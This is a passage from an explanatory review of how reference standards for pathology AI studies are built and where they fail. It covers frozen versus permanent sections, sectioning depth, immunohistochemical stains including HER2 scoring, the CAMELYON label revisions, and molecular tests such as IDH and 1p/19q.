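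The network was wrong in 14 patients and the pathologists in 17, for accuracies of 95.0% (printed as 94.6% in the paper) and 93.9%. No patient received a wrong answer from both, and Hollon and colleagues concluded that the network could help pathologists with difficult specimens. But unrelated errors would overlap in only about one patient (14 × 17 / 278 = 0.9), so finding no overlap is not surprising. Some errors may also have arisen because one piece contained less tumour than the other, and the counts cannot show how many. The trial enrolled only patients who had tissue to spare after routine diagnosis, which would tend to exclude the smallest biopsies, where sampling is most difficult.

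The problem is likely to be worst at the edge of a tumour. Byun, Won and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective multicenter assessor blinded pilot study using confocal laser endomicroscopy*, cut each of 74 brain samples into three pieces. One became a permanent section and one a frozen section, and a neuropathologist read laser microscope images of the third. To judge whether tumour was present, the study compared the frozen section and the laser images with the permanent section. In the 55 samples from tumour cores, the frozen section matched it in 52 and the laser images in 53. In the 13 samples from tumour margins, each method matched it in only nine (69%).

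Gliomas fade gradually into normal brain, so readings of two neighbouring pieces from the margin can differ and both be right. One reading may also be wrong, because sparse tumour cells are harder to recognise. The researchers sent the imaged piece for permanent storage, so a pathologist could later section it and see which explanation was correct.

*Deep learning for fluorescence confocal microscopy image interpretation in radical prostatectomy* describes a design that avoids dividing the tissue. A scanner images the whole surface of the removed prostate while it is still intact, and the researchers compare each of six areas with the matching surface on the final histology.

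A few studies use the frozen section itself as the reference. In *Validation of Artificial Intelligence–enhanced Stimulated Raman Histopathology for Intraoperative Margin Assessment*, Özkan, Schröder and colleagues (2025) studied 18 men having prostate surgery in Freiburg, Germany. A urologist looked for cancer at the margin on Raman images that an AI had coloured. The readings matched the frozen section in all three men with a positive margin and in 14 of the other 15.

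This comparison is reasonable for testing whether the AI could replace the frozen section, since surgeons act on that result today. It cannot show that the AI is more accurate than the frozen section, because any cancer that only the AI found would count as an AI error. FDA would call the results positive and negative percent agreement, although the researchers call them sensitivity and specificity. The 100% positive agreement comes from only three men, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 100%.

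### How studies of frozen slides built their labels

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A clinical-grade universal foundation model for intraoperative pathology*, built CRISP, a model trained on frozen sections from many parts of the body. For 98 retrospective tasks, they based the labels on permanent sections, IHC and molecular results, and a pathologist independently checked them. In the tasks that separated benign from malignant tissue, a slide counted as positive if it contained malignant areas, and a postoperative diagnosis alone can't establish whether a particular slide does.

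The researchers then ran a registered prospective study of 2,071 consecutive patients who had thyroid, breast or lung surgery in Guangzhou between November 2024 and July 2025. CRISP read 4,143 frozen slides without further training. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.975, meaning a randomly chosen positive case would score higher than a randomly chosen negative one 97.5% of the time. With the threshold set to detect 95% of positive cases, specificity was 81%.

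CRISP detected 40 of 41 larger metastases in sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes a cancer is likely to reach, and 7 of 8 micrometastases. Frozen slides are more likely to miss smaller deposits, so the choice of reference matters most for micrometastases. If four more patients had micrometastases that appeared only on the permanent sections, the detection rate would fall from 88% (7 of 8) to 58% (7 of 12).

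Some diagnoses cannot be settled on frozen sections. To decide whether a follicular thyroid tumour is malignant, a pathologist may have to examine its entire capsule, which is impractical during surgery. *Deep learning for multitask prediction on thyroid nodule frozen sections* took its labels from the postoperative paraffin diagnosis and excluded follicular neoplasms, which makes the test set easier. Zhao and colleagues instead gave "follicular-patterned tumours" a separate category in one of their thyroid tasks. This keeps the cases in the study, requires the model to identify only what the frozen section can show, and lets the surgeon know that a definite answer has to wait.

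PICTURE, an AI model developed by a team led by Harvard Medical School, distinguishes glioblastoma from primary central nervous system lymphoma. The two tumours can look alike under the microscope, but surgeons try to remove as much of a glioblastoma as possible, while doctors usually treat the lymphoma with chemotherapy and radiation. *AI Distinguishes Glioblastoma From Look-Alike Cancers During Surgery*, the school's news release by Pesheva, reports an evaluation on 2,141 slides. The model told the two tumours apart more than 98% of the time and did better than conventional frozen-section assessment at five hospitals in four countries.

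The 2,141 slides included both frozen and formalin-fixed sections, but a surgeon needs the accuracy for frozen slides alone. The pathologist may have used some of the formalin-fixed slides to make the final diagnosis, so the AI and the reference would share the same tissue, an advantage the AI doesn't have on frozen slides. The release also quotes the senior researcher, Kun-Hsing Yu, as saying that about 1 in 20 initial diagnoses changes after a later, more detailed reading. If a study used the initial diagnoses as its reference, about 5% of its labels would be wrong and a perfect model would score about 95%.

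A larger study is under way at Sun Yat-sen Memorial Hospital in Guangzhou, with a planned enrolment of 33,000. Tundra Space's *Development and Validation of an AI Foundation Model for Frozen-Section Pathology* (2026), a directory entry for the registered trial, describes the comparator only as "pathological reference standards", which could mean a new reading of the frozen slide or the final postoperative diagnosis. As the example with 12 cancers shows, the choice could change the reported sensitivity by a third.

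### How much tissue lies behind a negative result

Permanent sections are also only a sample of the specimen. Most of the block stays uncut, so a small tumour can be missing from both the reference sections and the slide the AI reads.

Women who inherit a harmful variant of the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene have a high risk of ovarian cancer, so doctors advise them to have their ovaries and fallopian tubes removed at around 40. Pathologists then search the tubes for serous tubal intraepithelial carcinoma (STIC), an early cancer confined to the tube's lining. Bouwmeester, Gootzen and colleagues (2026), in *Additional sectioning and AI‐assisted diagnosis reveal underdiagnosis of serous (pre)malignancies*, cite a 0.9% risk of later cancer in the lining of the abdomen if pathologists find no STIC, and up to 27.5% if they do.

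STICs have a median size of 1.5 mm, and pathologists examine the tube every 2 to 3 mm. If a lesion extends 1.5 mm along the tube and the sections are 3 mm apart, a section will pass through it about half the time.

Bouwmeester and colleagues cut new sections from the stored tissue of 19 BRCA carriers, one every 0.15 mm until each block was used up. This produced 1,437 sections, a median of 60 per woman. A pathology resident looked through them, then ran an AI model trained to find STIC and checked every area it marked. The resident and a gynaecological pathologist classified the suspicious areas using IHC.

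| Original diagnosis | Later abdominal cancer | Women | Found in the deeper sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No STIC or carcinoma | Yes | 5 | STIC or carcinoma in all 5 |
| No STIC or carcinoma | No | 5 | Nothing new |
| STIC | Yes | 5 | More STIC, no carcinoma |
| STIC | No | 4 | More STIC, carcinoma in 1 |

Sampling error explains the missed lesions in the five women in the first row. Neither the two readers who reviewed the original slides again nor the AI found STIC or carcinoma on them. The lesions appeared only when the laboratory cut deeper sections.

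The extra cutting produced most of the new findings, and the AI contributed little. STIC or a milder abnormality called a serous tubal intraepithelial lesion (STIL) was present on 84 of the deeper slides. The human review found 79 of these and the AI found 58, including five that the human review missed.

The researchers chose the five women because they had later developed cancer, so the study doesn't show that most negative reports are wrong. The resident also knew the outcomes, which may have influenced the choice of areas for IHC. Bouwmeester and colleagues cite mixed results from earlier studies with fewer extra sections. One found new STIC in only 4 of 56 women who later developed cancer. In another, doubling the number of sections raised the share with a lesion from 6.3% to 11.9%. A third found nothing new.

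Even so, the results show how the amount of cutting can change an AI's score. Suppose a model reads the original slides of the ten women in the first two rows and calls all ten negative. It makes no errors when scored against the original diagnoses, but when scored against the deeper sections it misses all five women with a lesion, even though none of those lesions was on a slide it received. Conversely, if a model found STIC on one of the deeper slides, scoring it against the original diagnosis would count that correct answer as a false positive.

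The diagnosis can change with depth. In 5 of 20 STICs, one edge of the lesion met the criteria for STIC but the opposite edge qualified only as STIL, because too few cells there stained for a marker of cell growth.

Negative results are easier to interpret when a study reports how many blocks the laboratory processed, how many sections it cut from each and how far apart the sections were. The laboratory should use the same cutting plan for every case. *Intraoperative Imprint Cytology Versus Frozen Section for Sentinel Lymph Node Assessment* describes a common alternative, in which the laboratory cuts deeper only when the intraoperative and permanent results disagree, but this does not find disease that both missed.

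### Treatment or delay between biopsy and surgery

A frozen section and its permanent section come from the same operation, but weeks or months can separate a biopsy from the surgery that follows, and the disease may change in that time. Chemotherapy or radiotherapy before surgery can destroy a tumour completely, and steroids can shrink a brain lymphoma within days. Sometimes the biopsy itself removes all of a small lesion. In each case, the surgical specimen may contain no tumour even though the biopsy reading was correct.

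Suppose 100 patients have cancer on their biopsy slides, all receive chemotherapy, and 20 have no tumour left at surgery. An AI that detects all 100 cancers would appear to have made 20 false positives, and its positive predictive value would be 80% instead of 100%.

If a patient goes untreated between biopsy and surgery, a correct biopsy reading can look like a missed cancer. The tumour may grow, spread or become more aggressive in that time, so a grade 2 biopsy followed by a grade 4 resection has at least three possible explanations: the reader misjudged the biopsy, the needle missed the worst area, or the tumour progressed. Rereading the biopsy slide can identify a misjudgement, but it can't distinguish a sampling error from progression.

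Researchers can limit the problem by setting in advance a maximum interval between biopsy and surgery, shorter for fast-growing tumours, and by recording any treatment given in between. For patients treated in that interval, the biopsy tissue is usually a better reference for whether cancer was present. The laboratory can cut and stain deeper sections from the biopsy block, and pathologists who have not seen the AI's answer can read them.

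## Settling doubtful diagnoses with immunohistochemistry

Immunohistochemistry settles many cases in which the pathologist can see the cells on the slide but can't tell what they are. Cutting deeper into the block doesn't help in these cases. For example, scattered tumour cells in a lymph node can resemble the immune cells around them, and a small prostate cancer can resemble a cluster of shrunken benign glands. Researchers can use the immunohistochemistry result to label an H&E image, or they can have the AI score the stain on the immunohistochemistry slide.

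### How an antibody stain works

The technician usually heats the section first, to expose proteins that formalin has masked, and then applies a primary antibody that binds to the target protein. After a wash, a secondary antibody carrying an enzyme binds to the primary one. The enzyme turns a colourless chemical brown wherever the antibodies have stuck. Haematoxylin then colours the nuclei for contrast. *Prognostic importance of mitosis quantification and PHH3 expression in oral epithelial dysplasia* describes a typical protocol: a rabbit antibody against the human protein, a goat antibody against rabbit antibodies, and haematoxylin.

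Brown colour shows only that the antibody bound to something. To make a diagnosis from it, the pathologist has to know which cells normally make the protein and where in the cell it belongs.

### Cytokeratin in lymph nodes

Cytokeratins are structural proteins of epithelial cells, the cells from which carcinomas arise. Lymphocytes don't make them, so a cytokeratin stain shows a breast cancer deposit as a brown patch in a blue lymph node. The stain also makes small deposits easier to measure, which matters because deposits are classified by size. A macrometastasis is larger than 2 mm, a micrometastasis is between 0.2 and 2 mm, and anything smaller counts as isolated tumour cells.

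A positive result shows that the node contains cells with cytokeratin. In a patient with breast cancer, these cells are usually metastatic, but some nodes contain harmless epithelial cells, and a biopsy needle can push cells from the breast into the lymph vessels. Some of the node's own supporting cells also stain with certain cytokeratin antibodies. The pathologist therefore checks whether the stained cells look like the patient's tumour.

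A negative result is even less certain, because the section may have missed a metastasis. Dutch laboratories must stain sentinel nodes for cytokeratin when the H&E slide shows no metastasis, but they still miss some metastases, according to Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*.

### Basal cells in the prostate

Benign prostate glands have an inner layer of secreting cells and an outer layer of basal cells. The most common form of prostate cancer lacks the basal layer. Pathologists look for this layer with antibodies against p63 or high-molecular-weight cytokeratin, two proteins found in basal cells.

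A positive result, seen as a brown ring around a suspicious gland, shows that basal cells are present, which nearly always means that the gland is not invasive cancer. However, cancer that spreads inside existing ducts keeps the ring, and a few cancers make the basal-cell protein p63 themselves.

The diagnosis of prostate cancer depends on the absence of basal-cell staining, which is weaker evidence than its presence. Some benign glands have gaps in the basal layer, so a thin section may show no basal cells, and a failed stain leaves every gland blank. The pathologist therefore checks that benign glands on the same slide have stained properly and looks for several suspicious glands without a ring of basal cells. Many laboratories add a stain for AMACR, an enzyme that most prostate cancers make in large amounts, although some benign glands make it too. Researchers who label glands as cancer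 only because they show no basal cells will mislabel some benign ones.

### Phosphohistone H3 in dividing cells

Pathologists grade many tumours partly by counting mitotic figures, which are dividing cells. On H&E, their condensed chromosomes form a dark clump that is easy to mistake for a dying cell. The phosphohistone H3 (PHH3) antibody binds to histone H3, a protein that packages DNA, only when the protein carries a phosphate group that cells add early in division. *OMG-Net* (2024) places this phosphate at serine 10 or serine 28.

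A positive nucleus is therefore good evidence that the cell has begun to divide, though it may not yet look different on H&E. Late in division, a mitotic figure can be obvious on H&E but doubtful on PHH3, as in an example shown in *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023). The protein can also deteriorate in storage. In *The value of phosphohistone H3 as a proliferation marker*, regrading breast cancers by PHH3 counts raised the grade of 29 tumours and lowered the grade of 17, most of which came from older blocks.

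Ganz, Marzahl and colleagues (2024), in *Information mismatch in PHH3-assisted mitosis annotation leads to interpretation shifts*, measured how much PHH3 staining changes the labels. Thirteen pathologists marked mitotic figures in 20 tumour regions, first on H&E alone and later with a PHH3 image of the same tissue laid over it. Agreement between each pathologist and the consensus of the others rose from an F1 score of 0.53 on H&E alone to 0.74 with PHH3. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and runs from 0 to 1.

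The number of figures that at least six pathologists accepted rose from 252 to 549, of which 308 were new. Three pathologists then looked at the new figures on H&E alone. At least two of the three judged 172 of them unrecognisable, although the pathologists often disagreed about individual cells (kappa 0.20).

Those 172 figures limit the sensitivity of any AI that reads only H&E. If the three pathologists were right, a model that found every recognisable figure would detect 377 of 549, a sensitivity of 69%. Ganz and colleagues saw this effect in their H&E detectors, which scored lower against PHH3-assisted labels than against H&E-only labels, even after training on the PHH3-assisted ones. A detector that received both H&E and PHH3 images did benefit from the more consistent labels.

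Despite the lower scores, the PHH3 labels may identify mitoses more accurately than H&E labels. They may still be unsuitable for tumour grading, because the grading cut-offs come from counts on H&E. In *Improving mitotic cell counting accuracy and efficiency using phosphohistone‐H3 (PHH3) antibody*, pathologists counted a median of 20 mitotic figures with a combined PHH3 and H&E stain, against 16 with H&E alone. An AI trained to reproduce the higher count would put some tumours in a higher grade unless the cut-offs were also revised.

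A reasonable compromise is to use PHH3 to find candidates and H&E to confirm them. Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this for the MIDOG 2025 competition in *Mitosis Detection in the Wild*. To be labelled as mitotic, a cell needed the right appearance on H&E and support from the PHH3 stain, and a third expert settled disagreements. The best of 18 teams reached an F1 score of 0.740 across 12 human and animal tumour types. This score can't be compared with the pathologists' 0.74 because the images and labels were different.

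### Matching the stain to the H&E image

An immunohistochemical stain can label an H&E image only if researchers know which cells correspond in the two images. To match them, researchers can restain the same section or stain the next one.

To restain a section, the laboratory scans the H&E slide, removes the glass coverslip, washes out the dyes, applies the antibody stain and scans the slide again. Software or a person then shifts and stretches one scan until it fits the other, a step called registration. Because both images show the same cells, a good registration can be accurate to the individual cell. The handling can tear or distort the tissue, and the organisers of MIDOG 2022 lost the PHH3 stain for two cases this way. Restaining also destroys the H&E slide, leaving only its scan.

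Staining the next section is simpler and keeps the original slide, but that section contains slightly different tissue, which matters more for smaller targets. Sections are 0.004 to 0.005 mm thick, so a deposit 0.2 mm across extends through 40 to 50 of them and will almost certainly appear on both slides. A dividing nucleus about 0.01 mm across extends through only two or three. The next section is therefore good enough for deciding whether a node contains a metastasis, but unreliable for checking individual mitotic figures.

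Restaining the same section and staining a neighbouring one lead to different labelling errors. After restaining, a shift of 0.01 mm between the images can move a label from a dividing cell to its neighbour. An AI that correctly identifies the dividing cell is then scored as making one false positive and one false negative. With neighbouring sections, the stain can show a tumour cell that is absent from the H&E image, even when the two images are perfectly aligned. Outlines copied from one section to the next will also be slightly wrong at the edges.

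Whole slides contain too many cells for people to label by hand. For *Whole-Slide Mitosis Detection in H&E Breast Histology Using PHH3 as a Reference* (2018), four observers labelled 778 mitotic and 1,093 non-mitotic examples on PHH3 slides. The researchers trained a neural network on these examples, ran it across the slides and transferred its detections to the matching H&E images. The resulting labels contain both the network's mistakes and errors in aligning the PHH3 and H&E images.

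### The CAMELYON labels and their revision

CAMELYON16 was a competition to detect breast cancer metastases on H&E slides of sentinel lymph nodes, and developers still test models on its data. It used 399 slides from two Dutch hospitals. As Litjens and colleagues describe, the organisers labelled them in stages:

1. The original pathology report supplied a provisional label.
2. A laboratory technician and a doctoral student examined every slide and outlined the metastases.
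3. One of two breast pathologists checked the outlines.
4. Where the H&E slide was unclear, the team consulted a neighbouring section stained for cytokeratin. They also used this stain to help draw the outlines.

The stain therefore resolved only doubts already raised, so an unsuspected metastasis could go undetected in the fourth step. The Dutch rule on H&E-negative nodes made this less likely, because the hospital should already have stained those nodes.

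The organisers later added 1,000 slides from five centres for CAMELYON17. They also examined slides where the best algorithms disagreed with the labels, and corrected the labels of three of the 1,399 slides. The small number is reassuring, but this check could not find wrong labels that the algorithms agreed with.

Ling, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Benchmark Dataset for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections*, rechecked all 1,399 slides. One pathologist checked the labels and outlines, and a senior colleague reviewed the work. They found wrong slide labels, inaccurate outlines and tumour that nobody had outlined. They removed 49 slides: 26 with changes caused by treatment, 12 with blurred areas, 4 with suspicious areas they could not settle, and 7 with poor staining or other quality problems.

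Eight of the 386 slides that remained from CAMELYON16 had only isolated tumour cells, a category the original organisers had meant to exclude. A model that missed those cells would have lost marks on a slide originally labelled "tumour" and gained them on one labelled "negative".

Ling and colleagues then trained and tested 12 classification methods on CAMELYON17 before and after the revision. The task was to sort slides into four groups: negative, isolated tumour cells, micrometastasis and macrometastasis. A method called CLAM-MB stayed at or near the top with each of three feature extractors, the models that turn image patches into numbers for the classifier:

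| Feature extractor | AUC before | AUC after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLIP | 89.2% | 89.3% | 60.6% | 61.4% |
| UNI | 95.0% | 95.9% | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Gigapath | 96.2% | 96.5% | 77.3% | 81.1% |

The AUC barely changed. F1 rose twice and fell once, by amounts comparable to the variation between repeated runs of the same method. Some other methods' scores changed more, and the rankings shifted somewhat. Because the revision altered both the training and the test slides, the comparison can't isolate the effect of better test labels.

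In a further experiment, returning the excluded slides to the training set usually made little difference, but returning them to the test set lowered the scores significantly. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that noisy test data can do harm. Another explanation is that blurred and treated tissue is harder to read even when its label is right, in which case excluding those slides also made the test set easier.

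### What a laboratory has to check

All of these labels assume that the stain itself worked. Two laboratories can stain the same tumour for the same protein and get different results, for several reasons:

- **Clone.** A clone is one particular version of an antibody, made by a single line of identical cells. Different clones can bind to different parts of the same protein, and with different strength.
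- **Fixation.** Too little time in formalin, or a different fixative, can change how much protein the antibody reaches.
- **Cut-off.** Somebody has to decide how many cells must stain, and how strongly, before the result is positive.
- **Controls.** The laboratory stains tissue known to contain the protein and tissue known to lack it. If the positive control is blank, a negative result on the patient's tissue means nothing.

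The College of American Pathologists' 2024 guideline, *Principles of Analytic Validation of Immunohistochemical Assays*, requires a new assay to agree with a comparator, or with the expected results, in at least 90% of test tissues before a laboratory reports results on patients. The test set needs at least 10 positive and 10 negative tissues for a laboratory's own diagnostic assay, and at least 20 of each for a predictive marker, which guides the choice of treatment. It should include weakly positive tissues and, where possible, tissues fixed in the same way as the patients' samples.

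If one stain has two scoring systems, the laboratory validates each separately. The laboratory also needs to test each new batch of antibody on at least one known positive and one known negative tissue, and to repeat the whole validation if it switches to a new clone.

An assay can meet these minimum standards and still produce many wrong labels. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 positive and 20 negative tissues, and the assay gets every negative right but misses four positives. Overall agreement is 36/40, or 90%, so the assay passes even though it missed a fifth of the positives. With only 40 tissues, the 95% confidence interval for overall agreement runs from 76% to 97%.

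The College of American Pathologists acknowledges that most of these assays have no readily available reference standard, so laboratories usually compare one stain with another. The guideline doesn't cover reading stains with the help of image analysis. Validating a stain therefore doesn't establish the accuracy of an AI that scores it, and the developer has to test the AI separately.

### When the AI has to score the stain

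HER2 is a growth-signal receptor on the surface of cells, and some breast cancers make far too much of it. Pathologists score the stain by how strongly it colours the cell membrane and whether it goes all the way round:

| Score | Membrane staining in tumour cells | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or faint and incomplete in 10% of cells or fewer | HER2-negative; "ultralow" if there is any staining |
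| 1+ | Faint and incomplete in more than 10% | HER2-low |
| 2+ | Weak to moderate and complete in more than 10% | Gene test decides between positive and low |
| 3+ | Strong and complete in more than 10% | HER2-positive |

An AI model follows a similar procedure. According to *HER2-Low Breast Cancer*, commercial programs find the invasive tumour cells, grade the membrane staining of each one, and convert the percentages of cells at each grade into a score.

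For years, the difference between a score of 0 and 1+ did not affect treatment, because both counted as negative. Then trials showed that trastuzumab deruxtecan, an antibody that carries a chemotherapy drug to cells with HER2, also helps patients with HER2-low metastatic cancer. The FDA approved it for HER2-low tumours in 2022 and for ultralow ones in 2025, as Precision Medicine Online's *AI Tools Stumped By HER2-Low Breast Cancer Just Like Pathologists, Study Finds* reports. Pathologists now have to distinguish between low levels of HER2 using a test designed to find large amounts of it.

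The boundary between HER2 scores of 0 and 1+ is unstable because the staining is barely visible and the 10% cut-off is sharp. If 8% of a tumour's cells stain, even a perfect reader who examines 100 cells at random will find more than 10 stained about 18% of the time, and will score the tumour 1+ instead of 0. Human readers also disagree about whether faint staining is present at all. Albuquerque, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence in classifying HER2 status*, cite a survey of 1,452 laboratories in which pathologists agreed on 0 versus 1+ in at most 70% of cases.

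A tumour with no HER2 staining is easier to score. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted HER2 interpretation for breast cancers in a multi-laboratory study*, 35 laboratories scored samples of the same 53 cancers. They all gave the same score to only 14, of which 13 were 0 and one was 3+. Stomach cancer is harder to score because its HER2 staining is often patchy. In *Multi-institutional assessment of HER2 immunohistochemistry in gastric and esophagogastric junction cancer*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 pathologists to score 460 cases. At least one pathologist gave a 0 in 217 cases, but none of those cases got a 0 from all 15.

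### Ten models on the same slides

The Digital PATH Project, run by Friends of Cancer Research, compared ten independently developed AI models on 1,124 slides from 733 breast cancer patients. McKelvey, Torres-Saavedra and colleagues, in *Agreement Across 10 Artificial Intelligence Models*, report the results. The researchers chose not to define a reference standard, so they measured agreement rather than accuracy. Seven of the models gave scores from 0 to 3+, which makes 21 pairs to compare, and three pathologists scored the slides as well. Stewart, in *Digital and Computational Pathology Tool Harmonization (PATH) Project*, gives the median agreement between pairs:

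| Distinction | Model with model | Model with pathologist | Pathologist with pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four scores | 65.1% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| 0 against the rest | 85.6% | 84.6% | 85.1% |
| 0 or 1+ against 2+ or 3+ | 79.9% | 81.1% | 86.3% |
| 3+ against the rest | 97.3% | 96.7% | 96.6% |

Precision Medicine Online reports agreement of 64% for category 0, 60% for 1+, 62% for 2+ and 88% for 3+. The many slides that were not 0 inflate the 85.6% agreement for "0 against the rest". McKelvey and colleagues report the two groups separately, with average agreement of 91.3% on slides that were not 0 and 65.3% on slides that were.

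One pair of models, compared on the 1,110 slides that both could score, illustrates what this could mean for patients. The first model scored 400 slides as 0, and the second only 124. On 244 slides, the first gave a 0 and the second a 1+. The first model would find 71% of the tumours with a score above 0 if the second were the reference standard, and the second would find 99% if the first were the reference, but these percentages don't establish which model is right.

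All the slides came from one laboratory in Antwerp, with the same antibody clone (4B5), fixative and type of scanner. Differences in staining between laboratories therefore can't explain the disagreement, but they would probably add to it in slides from more than one laboratory. The models mostly detected the same tumour cells but classified their staining differently. Stewart also lists crushed cells, staining artefacts, uneven staining across the tumour, and brown colour in benign cells or in cancer still confined to the ducts. Agreement generally improved when developers re-reviewed some of the difficult slides without seeing their earlier scores.

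The weak agreement between pathologists also limits what an accuracy study can show. Albuquerque and colleagues pooled 13 studies that compared AI with pathologists' scores and found a sensitivity of 97% for 3+ but only 69% for 1+. Some of the 31% of 1+ slides that the AI scored differently must be model errors, but another pathologist might have agreed with the model on others.

Agreement within a group doesn't show that its score is correct either. On four Digital PATH samples, all the models gave one score and all three pathologists gave another. More readings of the same stain could not establish which group was right, but measuring the protein directly might.

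## Using molecular tests as the reference

Molecular assays can fail, and two assays for the same alteration can give different results. Their results still look like a firmer reference for an AI than stains do, because a molecular test usually reports a named mutation or a number, whereas pathologists judge stains by eye. Their value as a reference also depends on whether the molecular result defines the disease or is only one piece of evidence for it.

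### When a molecular result defines the disease

*The 2021 World Health Organization classification of gliomas* describes a 53-year-old man with a mass in his right temporal lobe. The tissue looked like a grade 2 astrocytoma, but molecular tests found normal IDH genes, a TERT promoter mutation and extra copies of EGFR. Under the 2021 rules, these results make the tumour a grade 4 glioblastoma, whatever its grade appears to be on the slide.

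An AI that answered "grade 2 astrocytoma" would have agreed with the pathologist's reading of the H&E slide but been wrong by the reference standard. The two diagnoses differ in the tumor's DNA, and that difference may not be visible in the tissue.

Suppose 100 tumours all look like grade 2 astrocytomas. Molecular tests confirm 70 of them and reclassify the other 30 as glioblastomas. An AI that answers "astrocytoma" every time scores 100% against the pathologists' H&E reading and 70% against the integrated diagnosis. If the two groups look exactly alike, no reader can reliably do better than 70%. An AI that scores higher has found a visual pattern that pathologists don't use, and researchers can only detect that by testing the AI against molecular labels.

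In other diseases, a molecular result is only supporting evidence. Many papillary thyroid cancers carry a BRAF mutation, but pathologists diagnose the disease by its appearance, with or without the mutation. If 60 of 100 papillary cancers have the mutation and an AI recognises all 100, using BRAF as the reference would count 40 correct diagnoses as false positives. The mutation is a suitable reference only if the AI is meant to predict it.

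### IDH mutations

The IDH antibody binds only to the altered protein that the R132H mutation produces. This covers most cases. In *Practice of the New Integrated Molecular Diagnostics in Gliomas*, a study of 544 tumours at a Chinese hospital, R132H accounted for 199 of 214 IDH1 mutations. The antibody cannot detect the other IDH1 mutations or any mutation in IDH2.

*Towards a single-assay approach* compared the antibody with sequencing in 191 cases. Sequencing confirmed all 39 positive stains and found five other IDH variants among the 152 negative ones. Excluding one variant with no known link to disease, the antibody detected 39 of 43 mutations (91%). If the antibody had been the only reference, an AI that recognised the other four cases as IDH-mutant would have appeared to make four false positives.

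Agreement was much lower in *MGMT unmethylation and high levels of CD47 and TIGIT*, where the antibody and DNA tests matched in 107 of 125 gliomas (86%). Eleven tumours were positive only on the antibody test and seven only on the DNA tests.

Sequencing can also miss a mutation that the stain shows. *Molecular diagnostic testing of diffuse gliomas in the real-life setting* reports 10 tumours with a positive R132H stain in which sequencing at first found no mutation. More sensitive sequencing found it in eight. In the other two, mutated DNA probably made up too little of the sample to detect.

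Low tumour content causes this problem because a sample also contains DNA from normal cells. According to *Multicenter evaluation of the Idylla IDH1-2 Mutation Assay Kit*, IDH mutations in glioma almost always affect only one of a cell's two copies of the gene. If 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour, about 10% of the gene copies carry the mutation. Conventional (Sanger) sequencing becomes unreliable when that share falls below roughly 15 to 20%, so it requires a sample with 30 to 40% tumour cells. A pathologist, however, can spot a few brown cells among many blue ones on the stain. This is a good reason for a labelling rule to accept a clear positive stain without sequencing, as the sample hierarchy for gliomas does.

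Some samples give no usable molecular result. In the Chinese hospital, molecular testing produced a usable result in 482 of the 544 cases, so 62 (11%) had only the stain. Researchers who require sequencing for every label would have to exclude those cases.

Two samples from the same patient can also give conflicting results. *Methylation Profiling Identifies Stability of Isocitrate Dehydrogenase Mutation Over Time* reviewed 178 glioma patients with tissue from more than one operation. The pathology reports, which relied on the antibody, showed a change in IDH status in four patients. After retesting, the researchers concluded that no patient's status had changed. One of the four had a rare IDH2 mutation that the antibody cannot detect. So when a patient's IDH results differ between operations, a testing error is more likely than a change in the tumour.

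### Loss of 1p and 19q

To identify oligodendrogliomas, most laboratories use fluorescence in situ hybridization (FISH) to look for the loss of chromosome arms 1p and 19q. A technician applies one coloured probe to a short stretch of the arm being tested and another to the opposite arm of the same chromosome, then counts the spots in each nucleus. Fewer spots from the 1p probe than from its partner suggest that 1p is missing. Another method uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) to copy stretches of DNA that differ in length between a person's two copies of a chromosome. If normal tissue gives two lengths and the tumour gives one, the tumour has lost a copy of that stretch.

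*Diagnostic accuracy of 1p/19q codeletion tests in oligodendroglioma* (Brandner, McAleenan and colleagues, 2022) found no true gold standard among these tests, so it reports accuracy against two different references. In 15 studies with 915 participants, FISH had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96% when PCR was the reference. When FISH was the reference, PCR had a sensitivity and specificity of 94%. The paper rates the certainty of this evidence as low.

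FISH can falsely show loss of a whole arm when only a small piece is missing, because the probe covers only part of the arm. In the Chinese study, FISH showed loss of both arms in 20 tumours without an IDH mutation. This combination does not fit oligodendroglioma, and the researchers suspected that some of these results were false positives.

Sequencing a large panel of genes shows changes along the whole chromosome arm. *FoundationOne CDx testing accurately determines whole arm 1p19q codeletion status in gliomas* compared such a panel with FISH in 281 IDH-mutant tumours. FISH was positive in 147, and sequencing was positive in 139 of those and in none of the rest. The eight tumours on which the tests disagreed also had TP53 and ATRX alterations, which are typical of astrocytoma, and six of them had lost all or part of only one arm. Sequencing was therefore probably right in most of the eight.

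### HER2 copies and mismatch repair

In situ hybridization for HER2 counts copies of the gene in at least 20 tumour cells and compares that count with the count for a chromosome 17 marker. Under the usual American criteria, a breast cancer is positive if it has at least twice as many HER2 signals as chromosome 17 signals and an average of at least four HER2 signals per cell.

A tumour close to these limits can change category on a recount. If 20 cells contain 82 HER2 signals and 40 chromosome 17 signals, the average is 4.1 HER2 signals per cell, the ratio is 2.05 and the tumour is positive. If a second reader counts 78 HER2 signals instead, the average falls to 3.9 and the ratio to 1.95, and the tumour is negative. In a patchy tumour, the choice of area can matter even more, because cells with many HER2 copies may lie next to cells with a normal number.

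Mismatch-repair proteins correct copying errors in DNA. When a tumour loses one of them, short repeated stretches of DNA called microsatellites change length. Such tumours often respond to immunotherapy. A laboratory can stain for the four main repair proteins or measure the microsatellites by PCR or sequencing. In colorectal cancer, the two approaches agree in well over 90% of cases.

Immunohistochemistry and the DNA test disagree partly because the stain shows whether a repair protein is missing, while the DNA test detects the damage that follows. A mutation can disable a repair protein without stopping the antibody from binding to it, so the stain looks normal although the microsatellites are unstable. Conversely, loss of the protein MSH6 sometimes changes the microsatellites too little for PCR to detect. PCR can also miss the change when a sample contains few tumour cells.

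Even a small disagreement between two tests can affect an AI's score, because most tumours are negative. Suppose that, out of 1,000 colorectal cancers, 150 lack a repair protein on the stain and 145 have unstable microsatellites on PCR, with 140 positive on both. The tests agree in 98.5% of cases. An AI that reproduced the stain results perfectly would still have a positive predictive value of 93% (140/150) and a sensitivity of 97% (140/145) against PCR.

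### Methylation profiles and their thresholds

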